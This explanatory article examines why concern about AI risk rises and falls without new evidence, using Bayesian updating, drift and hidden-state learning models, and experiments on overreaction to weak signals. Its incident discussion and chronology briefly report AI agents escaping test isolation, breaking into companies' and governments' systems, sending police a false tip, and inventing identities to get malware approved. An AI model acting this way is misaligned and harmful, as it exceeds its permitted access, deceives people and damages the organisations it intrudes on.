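# How public and expert concern about AI risk fluctuates without new evidence

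## What counts as concern, and what counts as new evidence

Worry about artificial intelligence (AI) has risen and fallen several times since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People worry about fraud, lost jobs, cyberattacks, engineered diseases, and AI systems that slip out of human control, which some researchers think could lead to human extinction. Public argument about extinction was loud in the spring of 2023 and much quieter in 2024. By the end of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems, were proposing limits on the technology.

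One explanation for these movements is mood. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that "vibes" about AI have jumped around since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The other explanation is that people learned something new. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists four companies that admitted, between July and September 2026, that their models had hacked outside organisations, which is enough to explain why worry rose afterwards. Each explanation probably fits some episodes. Telling which one fits a given episode requires distinguishing the danger itself, the evidence about it, and the concern people express.

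Latent risk is the true level of danger, which nobody observes directly. People observe signals, which carry some information about the latent risk, such as a test result, an incident or an expert's statement. Every signal also contains noise, which comes from something other than the risk, such as a badly built test or a company's desire for publicity.

Latent risk can change. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. That seems right, and it means concern can change the risk itself. If worry leads companies to take more care, the danger may fall, and the worry will look overblown in hindsight even though it was sound.

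### Four cases

Sometimes the danger grows and people notice. Unlike chatbots, which only answer questions, AI agents carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test that should have kept it isolated. By September, YouGov had published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The natural interpretation is that agents had gained a new ability to do damage, which increased the danger, and public concern rose in response. But nobody can see the latent risk, so sorting a real episode into any of the four cases takes judgement.

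People often learn about a danger well after it has appeared. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June 2026, and the prime minister made this public 98 days later, on 24 September. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and Google confirmed it in September after a newspaper asked. Such gaps are common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a count of 59 incidents by Manifold Security, a firm that sells protection against them, in which the median delay from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Some of the delay occurs because the company itself doesn't know what happened. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated two of its incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. A person who became more worried in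 late September was reacting, reasonably, to something that had happened in spring or early summer.

Concern can also swing, meaning that it moves when neither the danger nor the evidence has changed. Good examples are hard to find because they require months in which nothing relevant happened, and AI has had few such periods. The usual candidate is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By Wiblin's account, its capabilities were on the existing trend, yet the public considered it a flop, and that autumn people talked about AI progress stalling. The release gave people who had expected the trend to continue no reason to change their views, but it was new evidence for anyone who had expected a leap. Wiblin adds that agents at the time were too unreliable to use, which was real evidence. The mood was also more directly about the pace of AI than its danger.

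In the last case, the danger changes while concern stays flat. Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026) describes a small but clear example. India's cybersecurity agency found that AI models under test had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. None of the organisations noticed until the AI companies told them. The autumn of 2025 may be a larger example. Wiblin argues that even on the most pessimistic reading of the data, AI was advancing as fast then as it ever had. If danger grows with capability, the public was calming down while the risk went up. Whether that autumn was a mood swing or complacency depends on how closely one ties danger to capability, and people who agree on every benchmark score can still disagree about that.

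### Belief, concern, attention, salience

People use "concern" for several things that researchers measure differently. Belief is the probability a person gives to a stated outcome, for example that AI will cause a catastrophe before 2100. Concern in the strict sense is how worried people say they are. Attention is how much they search, read, write or talk about the subject, whatever they believe about it. Salience is how high they rank it against other issues. Policy attention is the time, statements, bills and institutions that governments devote to it. A timeline is a separate quantity, a forecast of when AI of a stated capability will arrive, and it does not imply danger without a further argument.

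An engineer at an AI company might put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and talk about little else. She might also truthfully tell a pollster that she is as excited about AI as she is concerned, and vote in November based on the cost of rent. Her father might never have searched for the subject or know how to put a number on the risk, but tell the same pollster that he is very worried. She would score high on belief and attention but low on salience, and he would score high only on concern.

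Measures of concern also diverge in real data. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Larger shares said the same of government corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement. General unease also differs from personal worry. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, about half the share of adults who tell pollsters that AI concerns them more than it excites them.

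In 2024 attention to AI risk fell while policy activity grew. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, a post on an AI investor's blog, describes the safety debate as "much cooler" than the year before, at a time when leading companies had begun giving their most powerful models to British and American government institutes to test before release. Concern that year would therefore seem to be fading if measured by searches, but growing if measured by the number of government bodies.

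Measured concern depends partly on how the question is asked. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle option when a pollster offers one (37% did in a recent Pew survey), which reduces the share with a positive view. All five surveys still found more negative than positive views, so wording affects the size of each share more than which is larger. An apparent rise in concern between two polls with different wording may therefore come from the wording rather than a change in opinion.

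### Prior, posterior and sampling error

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before a signal arrives; the posterior is the probability afterwards. Updating is the move from one to the other, and Bayesian updating makes the move in the proportion that probability theory requires. The rule is easiest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the signal if the claim is true ÷ probability of the signal if it is false)

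Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI agents will cause a major disaster within five years. She then hears that an agent has escaped from a test, and she judges such news three times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. Her odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. A friend who started at 1% hears the same news, judges it the same way and ends near 3%. Both have updated correctly, even though one estimate rose by fifteen percentage points and the other by two.

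On the second day another newspaper runs the story. Once the escape has happened, that article is equally likely whether or not a disaster is coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their estimate. If the woman whose estimate is now 25% treats the article as a second escape, she will raise her estimate to 50%, and to 75% if she does the same with a third article. She will then have updated three times on one incident, when only the first update was justified.

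How surprising a signal is also depends on what the observer already expected. When Wiblin reviewed the evidence from 2026, he did not count the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete as a reason to change his forecast, because he had expected it. He did count the arrival of useful agents, which came about a year earlier than he had expected.

Poll results can also change when opinions haven't, because of sampling error: a different sample would have given a slightly different answer. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points either way for a November 2026 survey of 10,247 American adults. By the usual convention, this means that if Pew drew fresh samples repeatedly, about 95 in 100 would land within 1.4 points of the figure for the whole population. The margin for a change between two such surveys is about 2 points, because both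 carry error. Most polls are much smaller. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by 4 points by chance alone, which is enough for a headline. The margin also covers only sampling error. The cumulative response rate was 3% after counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it, and formulas for sampling error can't be used to work out how the other 97% would have answered.

A Greek news report shows both problems. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* said that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time, according to Chapman University's yearly survey. The survey had never included questions specifically about AI before. Fear of AI harming politics came third, at 51.9%, and fear of a loved one falling seriously ill stood at 51.8%, a difference of about one person among the 1,221 respondents.

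### What counts as new

A signal is new evidence for a person if it would be more likely at one level of danger than at another, and the person has not already taken it into account. Test results and incidents usually qualify, and a year in which predicted harms don't occur can too. Air Street Press attributes part of the cooling of concern in 2024 to failed predictions: deepfakes did not wreck elections, and agents proved too brittle for most of the sophisticated crimes people had imagined. These failures are reasons to worry less. The same post also mentions that AI companies had money to raise and that the coming Trump administration was unlikely to care much about safety. Those facts gave people reasons to talk less about the danger, but they are not evidence about how large it is.

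A repeated headline fails the second condition, but it can be hard to recognise as a repeat. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic would postpone training its next large model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, covered this as a revelation. But according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the sceptical commentator's blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October. The essay added detail, and many people who do not read filings first heard of the delay from it. For an investor who had read the filing, most of the news was five weeks old. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* followed the announcement with a list of incidents from July to September, all already public.

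Separate incidents can also overlap. When Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company, the testing contractor, Irregular, said the fault in the test environment was the one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The two disclosures therefore provide much less evidence than two independent incidents would.

Old arguments are harder to classify. They contain no new facts about the world, and an ideal reasoner would have worked out their implications long ago. Real people have not, so someone who hears a good argument for the first time can have a good reason to change her mind. In March 2023 the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for AI development to be shut down, bringing arguments he had made for well over a decade to a mass readership. Readers who found them convincing were not being irrational. But if millions of people hear the case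 for alarm in one month and the replies to it over the next year, average belief will rise and fall without any new facts or any change in the danger. Hearing the same argument a fifth time should not change a person's mind any further. The fair test of a change of mind is whether it survives the best counterargument.

A famous person's change of mind is evidence only to the extent that it reflects private information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that over a few months he became convinced that the industry must slow down, in part because AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. He sees unreleased models, so his testimony gives outsiders some evidence. But he also runs a company that was about to sell shares, and Tech Trenches complains of having heard "this song since 2019". A warning that would have come whatever the facts were has a likelihood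 ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's beliefs. Some apparent changes of mind are only changes of subject. Air Street Press contrasts Amodei's warning to Congress in 2023 with his optimistic manifesto of 2024, but in 2026 he says he had been writing about both the benefits and the dangers all along.

First use of a new model is the hardest of these to judge. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later, after trying new ones, compared their effect on his profession to an earthquake. Part of what he learned was available to anyone who followed the published benchmarks. He also learned whether an agent can finish a real job unsupervised, which benchmarks measure badly and an afternoon's use measures rather well. So the experience counts as evidence about capability. It becomes evidence about danger only when combined with a view of how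 capability and danger are connected, which a person who goes straight from being impressed to being frightened has left out.

### Chronology

For 2026, the table gives the date an event became public and adds the date of the event itself in brackets if it was much earlier. The dates from July to October come mainly from the Associated Press, and the date of the pause in training comes from Ortutay (2026), *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. For November, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* covers the suit by advocacy groups, the public statement and Anthropic's share sale; CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* covers the state's suit; Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report the new bills in *Policy can still work on short timelines*; and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the two statements of 30 November.

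| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a pause in training the most advanced AI |
| Early May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, leaves Google to warn about AI |
| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction |
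| October–November 2023 | President Biden issues an executive order on AI; Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| 2024 | The public debate cools; government institutes test new models before release |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| November–December 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5; programmers take up coding agents in large numbers |
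| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI says its AI hacked Hugging Face |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic says its models hacked three organisations |
| 5 August 2026 | Meta says one of its models hacked another company |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 18 September 2026 | Google confirms that Gemini hacked three companies (May) |
| 24 September 2026 | Australia's prime minister discloses an OpenAI agent's entry into a government portal (18 June) |
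| 25–26 September 2026 | OpenAI says its agents interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, then pauses training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 9 October 2026 | Anthropic says a model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police (18 July) |
| 15 October 2026 | India's cybersecurity agency reports intrusions by AI models under test |
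| 23 October 2026 | Anthropic says its model Mythos 5 invented identities to get malware approved (summer) |
| 3 November 2026 | US midterm elections |
| 12 November 2026 | Four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack |
| 18–19 November 2026 | Critics publish a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking; Anthropic's shares begin trading the next day |
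| By 20 November 2026 | California unveils AI safety proposals; a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, appears |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei announces the training delay and proposes federal legislation; OpenAI's leaders propose limits on superintelligence hours later |

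## How beliefs can swing while the risk stays the same

AI has had too few months without notable developments for the historical record alone to show whether beliefs would change if the risk stayed constant. A mathematical model can show this because the modeler sets the level of risk. In the simplest model, the risk is constant and people learn about it from imperfect news.

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of an event's odds. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20, and a 50% risk has log-odds of 0. Unlike probabilities, which stop at 0 and 1, log-odds have no limits, so noise can push an estimate up or down by the same amount wherever it starts. Log-odds also turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so news that triples the odds always adds 1.10 to the log-odds.

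Call the latent risk x, in log-odds. Each month brings one signal:

y = x + noise

The noise follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of r. The square root of r, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical miss. If r = 1, the signals are poor. With a true risk of 10%, about two-thirds of monthly signals, each taken alone, would point to a risk between 4% and 23%.

### Learning about a fixed risk

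Suppose first that the learner knows x never changes. Pastor and Veronesi (2009), in *Learning in Financial Markets*, a survey of how investors learn, give the rule for this case:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (signal − old estimate)

The weight on each monthly signal is V/(V + r), where V is the variance of the learner's belief just before the signal arrives and r is the variance of the signal's noise. The learner should therefore rely more on the news when she is very unsure, and more on what she already thinks when she has good reason to distrust the news. Each signal also reduces V, because it raises 1/V by 1/r.

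If V starts at 1 and r is 1, the first month's signal gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the twelfth 1/13. After five years the weight is 1/61, so a surprising month moves the learner's estimate about one-thirtieth as much as an equally surprising month did at the start. An unlucky first year can mislead her, but she was right to change her estimate then, because she had little else to go on. As the signals accumulate, her estimate approaches 10% and the swings shrink toward zero.

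### Learning about a risk that may be moving

Now suppose she thinks x may drift, taking a random step each month with an average of zero and a variance of q. Old signals go stale, because they were about a risk that may since have moved. Let P be her uncertainty just before a signal arrives. The signal cuts it from P to Pr/(P + r), and then the possible drift adds q. In the long run the two effects balance:

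P = q + Pr/(P + r)

Multiplying both sides by P + r and cancelling gives P² − qP − qr = 0, whose positive solution is

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

The weight on each new signal therefore settles at

K = P/(P + r)

Shephard (2013) derives an equivalent formula in *Martingale unobserved component models*. He credits the economist John Muth with linking this kind of learning, in 1960, to a familiar forecasting shortcut that averages all past observations, giving each a fixed fraction less weight than the one after it. The updating rule is a simple case of the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. Unless q is zero, K never falls to zero, so this learner never stops reacting.

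To illustrate the mechanism, let q = 0.04 and r = 1, which are not estimates for AI. With this q, the steps typically add up to 0.69 in log-odds over a year, which doubles or halves the odds. The learner therefore thinks a 10% risk could easily be 5% or 18% a year later, although the actual risk stays at 10% throughout.

P = (0.04 + √0.1616)/2 ≈ 0.221

K = 0.221/1.221 ≈ 0.18

Each month her error is 1 − K times last month's error plus K times the new noise. The long-run variance of her estimate, S, must therefore satisfy S = (1 − K)²S + K²r, which gives

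S = Kr/(2 − K) ≈ 0.10

That is a standard deviation of about 0.32 in log-odds. Her belief lies between 7.5% and 13% about two-thirds of the time, and in roughly one month in twenty it is below 5.6% or above 17%. These figures convert her best estimate directly to a probability. Averaging over her remaining uncertainty would raise a 10% belief by a bit under one percentage point. Any disturbance shrinks to 82% of its size each month, so half of it remains after about 3.5 months and a tenth after about a year.

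Three months in a row with noise one standard deviation too high raise her estimate from 10% to about 15%. If the news is then average, her estimate falls to 12% three or four months later and is within half a point of 10% after a year. Anyone who charted it would see a scare followed by a cooling-off, and would probably look for a speech or an election that caused each, even though both came only from noise.

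Whether she has made a mistake depends on the standard. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) say that a person overreacts when a signal moves her further from her prior than Bayes' rule would. Given what she believes about drift, she doesn't overreact. But a learner who knew the risk was fixed, and had already seen five years of signals, would hardly have moved. The extra movement is a swing in the strict sense, even though she has broken no rule of probability, because it comes from her false belief that the risk drifts.

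Psychologists have used the same mismatch to describe real people. *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* models how people play a game in which they choose between options that pay varying rewards. The model treats players as if they thought the average rewards might drift, although the averages never changed. This false assumption is deliberate, because it lets the model reproduce the behavior of players who give recent rewards too much weight.

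### Misjudging the noise

K depends only on the ratio of q to r, so a learner who thinks the noise has a quarter of its real variance behaves exactly like one who thinks the drift has four times the variance. Throughout the table, the true risk is 10% and the true noise variance is 1, and only the learner's assumptions differ. The usual range is one standard deviation either side, which covers about two-thirds of months.

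| What the learner assumes | Weight on each new signal | Usual range of belief | Half of a disturbance remains after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower drift (q = 0.01, r = 1) | 0.10 | 8.2% to 12.2% | 6.9 months |
| The worked example (q = 0.04, r = 1) | 0.18 | 7.5% to 13.2% | 3.5 months |
| Half the real noise variance (q = 0.04, r = 0.5) | 0.25 | 7.1% to 13.9% | 2.5 months |
| A quarter of the real noise variance (q = 0.04, r = 0.25) | 0.33 | 6.7% to 14.7% | 1.7 months |

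People can easily underrate noise variance by a factor of four if they count four articles about one incident as four incidents, because the average of four independent reports has a quarter of the noise variance of one report. Their beliefs then swing more widely and recover faster, so they look more excitable than the woman in the worked example. People may overreact even without the repetition. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that subjects in laboratory tests treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were.

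Noise and drift are also hard for a learner to tell apart, because both make the news more surprising. An ideal learner would give new signals more weight when the surprise comes from drift and less when it comes from noise. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, built a model learner that estimates both at once. When they disabled the part that detects noise, the learner treated noise as drift and learned too fast. They suggest that something similar happens in anxiety disorders. This hypothesis is supported mainly by simulations that reproduce earlier results, and because it concerns a clinical condition, it would be a stretch to apply it to people who worry about AI.

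Overestimating the noise in new information leads people to underreact to it, which is safer than overreacting, at least when the truth is fixed. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer cite a proof that a learner who keeps underreacting to repeated information still reaches the truth eventually, while one who overreacts may never reach it.

### Many readers, one feed

The worked example has only one learner, but public opinion is an average over millions of people, and averaging can remove noise. Suppose 1,000 people each learn as in the example, but from private signals with independent noise. Each person's belief still wanders between 7.5% and 13%, but their errors mostly cancel in the average. The standard deviation of their average log-odds is 0.32/√1,000, or about 0.01, so the average belief stays within a tenth of a percentage point of 10% in most months. A pollster would therefore report no change,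 even though people disagreed with their neighbours and changed their minds throughout the year.

If all 1,000 people receive the same signal, their errors don't cancel out, and the average belief fluctuates just as much as one person's. A larger poll doesn't help, because it reduces only sampling error. If the whole country has misread the same month of news, a survey of 10,000 adults will accurately measure a mistaken belief.

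Real audiences fall between these cases. Suppose a share ρ of the noise variance is common to everyone and the rest is private. The signals of N people then contain only as much information as this number of independent ones:

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, a thousand people are worth about five independent people, and adding another million doesn't raise that above five. Their average belief usually lies between 8.8% and 11.3%. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth two, and the range widens to 8.2% to 12.2%. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) treats the problem more generally. It derives upper bounds on how precise a set of dependent sources can be, and the smaller number of independent sources that would be worth as much.

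Shared noise is probably normal for a subject that few people can observe directly. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains that judgments are rarely independent because people watch the same news, browse the same websites and have the same cognitive biases. An adviser who shares someone's biases makes the same mistakes, and the paper investigates whether people trust such an adviser because he agrees with them. Talking to each other can add to the shared noise. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), people who can see one another's predictions make more similar ones, and the group's accuracy can fall.

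Experts have the same problem. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies a decision-maker who consults several experts whose opinions are interdependent because they have seen some of the same information. If twenty AI researchers all read one company's account of an incident, they may interpret it better than a layman would, but their twenty opinions still rest on one incident. In the model, a single noisy signal would be enough to make all twenty more worried in the same week, even though their agreement would look like confirmation.

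### When people think the risk can jump

A learner who expects gradual change reacts equally strongly to every surprise of a given size. But public moods can stay flat for a long time and then turn within weeks. Economists found a similar pattern in the stock market and explained it with hidden states, which are conditions that investors can't observe and that switch at unpredictable times.

They wanted to explain why share prices move much more than the profits and dividends behind them. Pastor and Veronesi put the volatility of American stock returns since the Second World War at 17% a year and the volatility of dividend growth at only 5%. Part of the explanation is that a good dividend raises the price twice, once for the money itself and again because investors now expect faster growth. Barsky and De Long proposed in 1993 that investors think the growth rate drifts, so they average past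 growth with less weight on older figures, as in the worked example.

But drift alone keeps uncertainty constant, so it can't explain why market volatility was as low as 10% a year in the mid-1990s and reached 70% in October 2008. The models in David (1997) and Veronesi (1999) can explain this because they let the underlying growth rate jump between hidden states. When the news is far from what investors expected, they begin to suspect a jump. If one has happened, their past data are of little use, so their uncertainty rises and they react more to whatever comes next.

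Suppose a woman thinks a danger is either low, with a 10% chance of disaster, or high, with a 40% chance, and that it has a 2% chance each month of switching from one level to the other. In fact, it stays low throughout. Bad news arrives in a quarter of months when the danger is low and three-quarters of months when it is high, so a month with bad news triples the odds she gives to the danger being high, and a month without it divides them by three.

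After a long quiet period she gives the high state a probability of about 1%, so her overall estimate of the risk is 10.3%. One bad month raises it to 12.5%, a second to 17.5%, and a third to 25.5%. The rises grow from about two points to five and then eight, though the news is equally bad each time, because news has the most effect on someone who is undecided between the states. One good month then brings her estimate down to 18%. Even if the danger stayed at 10% throughout, three bad months in a row would occur by chance about once every seven years, and each such run would make her look alarmed where she had looked complacent before.

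Prices can react more unevenly to good and bad news than beliefs do. In the model in *Stock Market Overreaction to Bad News in Good Times* (Veronesi, 1999), share prices fall too far when bad news interrupts a good period, and rise too little when good news arrives during a bad one. Bad news in good times makes investors both more pessimistic and less certain, and both push prices down. Good news in bad times makes them more optimistic but also less certain, so the two effects partly cancel. The investors' beliefs follow Bayes' rule throughout. The asymmetry comes from their wish to protect themselves against uncertainty, so it would carry over to AI only if people find it worrying not to know which state they are in. It is therefore plausible that concern about AI risk would show the same asymmetry, but there is less reason to expect it in beliefs about the risk.

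*The Reaction of Stock Returns to News About Fundamentals* presents a model in which outside signals, such as economic indicators, are more precise in some states of the economy than in others. This difference can even make prices fall on good news. If reports about AI are likewise more trustworthy in some periods than in others, it can be reasonable to react differently to two identical headlines.

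*A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) describes an investor who uses Bayes' rule but has the wrong model of company earnings. Earnings follow a random walk, so a rise is as likely as a fall whatever happened before. The investor thinks they switch between a regime where surprises tend to reverse and one where they tend to continue, and he tries to work out which regime he is in. Usually he believes in reversal and gives too little weight to a single piece of good news. After a string of good news he concludes that a trend has begun, overpays for the stock, and is disappointed. More data don't correct his mistake, because he never considers that earnings might be random. By analogy, someone who thinks that AI scares usually fade but occasionally escalate would dismiss the first incident and overreact to the fourth, even if the four were unrelated.

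These models show that many sensible people can become alarmed together and then calm down together without panic, stupidity or a manipulative press. It is enough for people to share a source of noisy news and reasonably suspect that the world may have changed. But the models contain no data about AI, so they can't show that opinion about AI behaves this way. With a free choice of q, r and ρ, they can reproduce large swings in concern or steady concern equally well. People might also reason less well than the models assume.

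In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024) built an index of expected long-term earnings growth for S&P 500 companies and found that it predicts later forecasting errors and returns. They conclude that good news makes investors too optimistic, whereas Pastor and Veronesi see rational learning behind many of the same market patterns. Economists have decades of prices to study, and company accounts eventually show whether the optimists were right. AI risk has no equivalent of those accounts, so a good fit between one of these models and a chart of public worry would prove very little.

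### If the danger really does drift

A critic can object that the worked example is unfair because the learner believes the risk drifts when it is actually fixed, whereas the danger from AI plainly does change as companies release more capable systems and governments write rules for them. If x really drifts with variance q, 0.18 is the best weight to give each new signal, and the learner who thinks the risk is fixed gives new signals too little weight. If she had started with the same numbers when ChatGPT came out and received one signal a month, she would have given the news of July 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, a weight of about 2%.

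The objection is right about AI, so we can't treat every movement in belief as an error. But people react by the right amount only if their idea of q is roughly correct, and nobody knows what q is. Growth in capability isn't necessarily drift, either. If x is the chance of a catastrophe before 2100, it already includes the effect of the progress everyone expects over the next few years, so only progress that is faster or slower than expected should change it.

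Even when the risk really is drifting, the learner's estimate is still noisy. In the worked example, it typically misses the true risk by 0.43 in log-odds, so when the true risk is 10%, she may well estimate 7% or 14.5%. If everyone follows the same news, everyone is wrong in the same direction.

The size of her monthly changes in belief also wouldn't show whether the risk is drifting or constant. Her belief typically moves by 0.20 in log-odds each month if the risk drifts as she supposes, and by 0.19 if it is constant. The difference shows up only over longer periods, because changes caused by noise reverse, unlike those that track a real shift. Over two years, her belief typically moves by 0.98 if the risk drifts and by 0.44 if it is constant. At the end of November 2026, ChatGPT had been public for four years, which is enough for two such periods.

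## Laboratory evidence on overreaction and copied opinions

The learners in the models above apply Bayes' rule correctly, even when they misjudge how noisy the news is or how fast the risk drifts. Real people may misapply the rule. An experimenter can check whether they do, because she sets the strength of each signal and can calculate the right answer.

### Weak signals and strong ones

In the main experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants saw the make-up of two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds in mirror-image proportions. A computer picked a deck at random and drew one card. Participants saw the card's suit and gave the percentage chance that it came from each deck. The more the decks differed, the stronger the evidence the card provided. Five hundred people played 12 rounds each online, and accurate answers raised their chance of a $100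 bonus. The experiment used 16 strengths of evidence, ranging from cards that pointed to the right deck 50.5% of the time to cards that did so 95.3% of the time.

Economists already had results from about 500 versions of this kind of task, and most showed people reacting too little. But no version with a single card-like signal had used one that was less than 60% reliable. In this study, participants overreacted to signals that were less than about 64% reliable and underreacted to more reliable ones. At 64%, a card multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong.

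A simple formula fits the average answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the amount a signal adds to the log-odds. Suppose one deck has 874 spades and 791 diamonds, and the other has the reverse. Someone who starts at 50% and sees a spade should move to 52.5% for the first deck, so the spade's strength is 0.10. The formula gives a perceived strength of 0.153, which means the typical participant moves to 53.8%, about one and a half times as far as they should.

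The table applies the formula to stronger cards and to someone who starts at 10%. The 10% columns are an extrapolation, because Augenblick and colleagues tested no starting point below 25%. In a follow-up experiment, they found the same pattern at starting points of 25%, 33% and 50%.

| Reliability of the signal | Correct belief, from 50% | Typical belief, from 50% | Correct belief, from 10% | Typical belief, from 10% |
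|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 52.5% | 53.8% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.7% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| 95.3% | 95.3% | 88.4% | 69.1% | 45.8% |

The error from overreacting to one weak signal is tiny, so such errors matter only if weak signals are common. Ten of the weakest signals in the table, all pointing the same way, should raise a belief from 10% to 23%. Someone who overreacted to each in turn would reach 34%. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because participants who saw three cards at once reacted less than they did to a single card of the same total strength.

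Augenblick and colleagues think people usually know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shift their estimate of its strength towards a moderate value. In support of this, the pattern was stronger in people whose answers were more erratic, in people who did worse on a short reasoning test, and in the early rounds, before participants had much practice. When the two decks were identical, 96% of participants answered exactly "50%", so the pattern wasn't simply due to a dislike of that answer.

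Five hundred basketball fans made the same mistake with a subject they knew. They estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot in an imagined game, and the researchers compared their estimates with those of a calculator based on past games. Fans gave first-quarter baskets, which are weak evidence about who will win, about 1.6 times the proper weight. They gave fourth-quarter baskets less than two-thirds of the proper weight.

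People also pay too much for weak evidence and buy too little stronger evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before guessing. Most bought at least one card that was 52.5% reliable, although it was worth less than its 50-cent price. When the cards were 73% reliable, the best choice was to buy three, but 81% of participants bought fewer. If news works the same way, people will follow minor AI stories too closely and read too few long technical reports.

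### Betting and financial markets

Small bonuses may not make people think hard, so the researchers also looked at markets. Nobody knows the correct probability on any given day, but beliefs can still be tested, because someone who keeps changing her mind for good reasons must, on average, become more certain. If p is her probability, the sum of the squared changes in p, called movement, should on average equal the fall in p(1 − p), which measures her uncertainty. If p rises three percentage points and then falls back, movement is 0.0018 and uncertainty has not fallen. Movement beyond the fall in uncertainty is called excess movement.

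Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to about 260,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, and to S&P 500 index options with 955 expiry dates. In all five sports, the odds moved too much early in the game, when each development revealed little, and too little towards the end. Option prices moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry, after which the excess disappeared or reversed. Traders with real money at stake behaved much like people guessing about cards, though the test can't identify the cause, since neglecting prior probabilities would also produce excess movement.

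A forecast about AI catastrophe before 2100 resembles a contract very far from expiry. If the analogy holds, people will overreact to most of a given week's news about it.

### Forecasts and vague beliefs

How strongly people react to new information also depends on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them about either a hidden state or a future outcome. Participants underreacted when they inferred the state and overreacted when they forecast the outcome. After an AI incident, a poll asking how dangerous AI is might therefore show a smaller change than a poll asking the same people whether a worse incident will happen next year.

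Surveys of economic forecasters also mostly show overreaction. Bastianello and Imas (2025) report in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* that forecasters instead lean towards underreaction over short horizons and when the thing they forecast changes slowly. For AI risk, these findings suggest overreaction because the question is long-range, but underreaction if the risk changes slowly, as it may well do.

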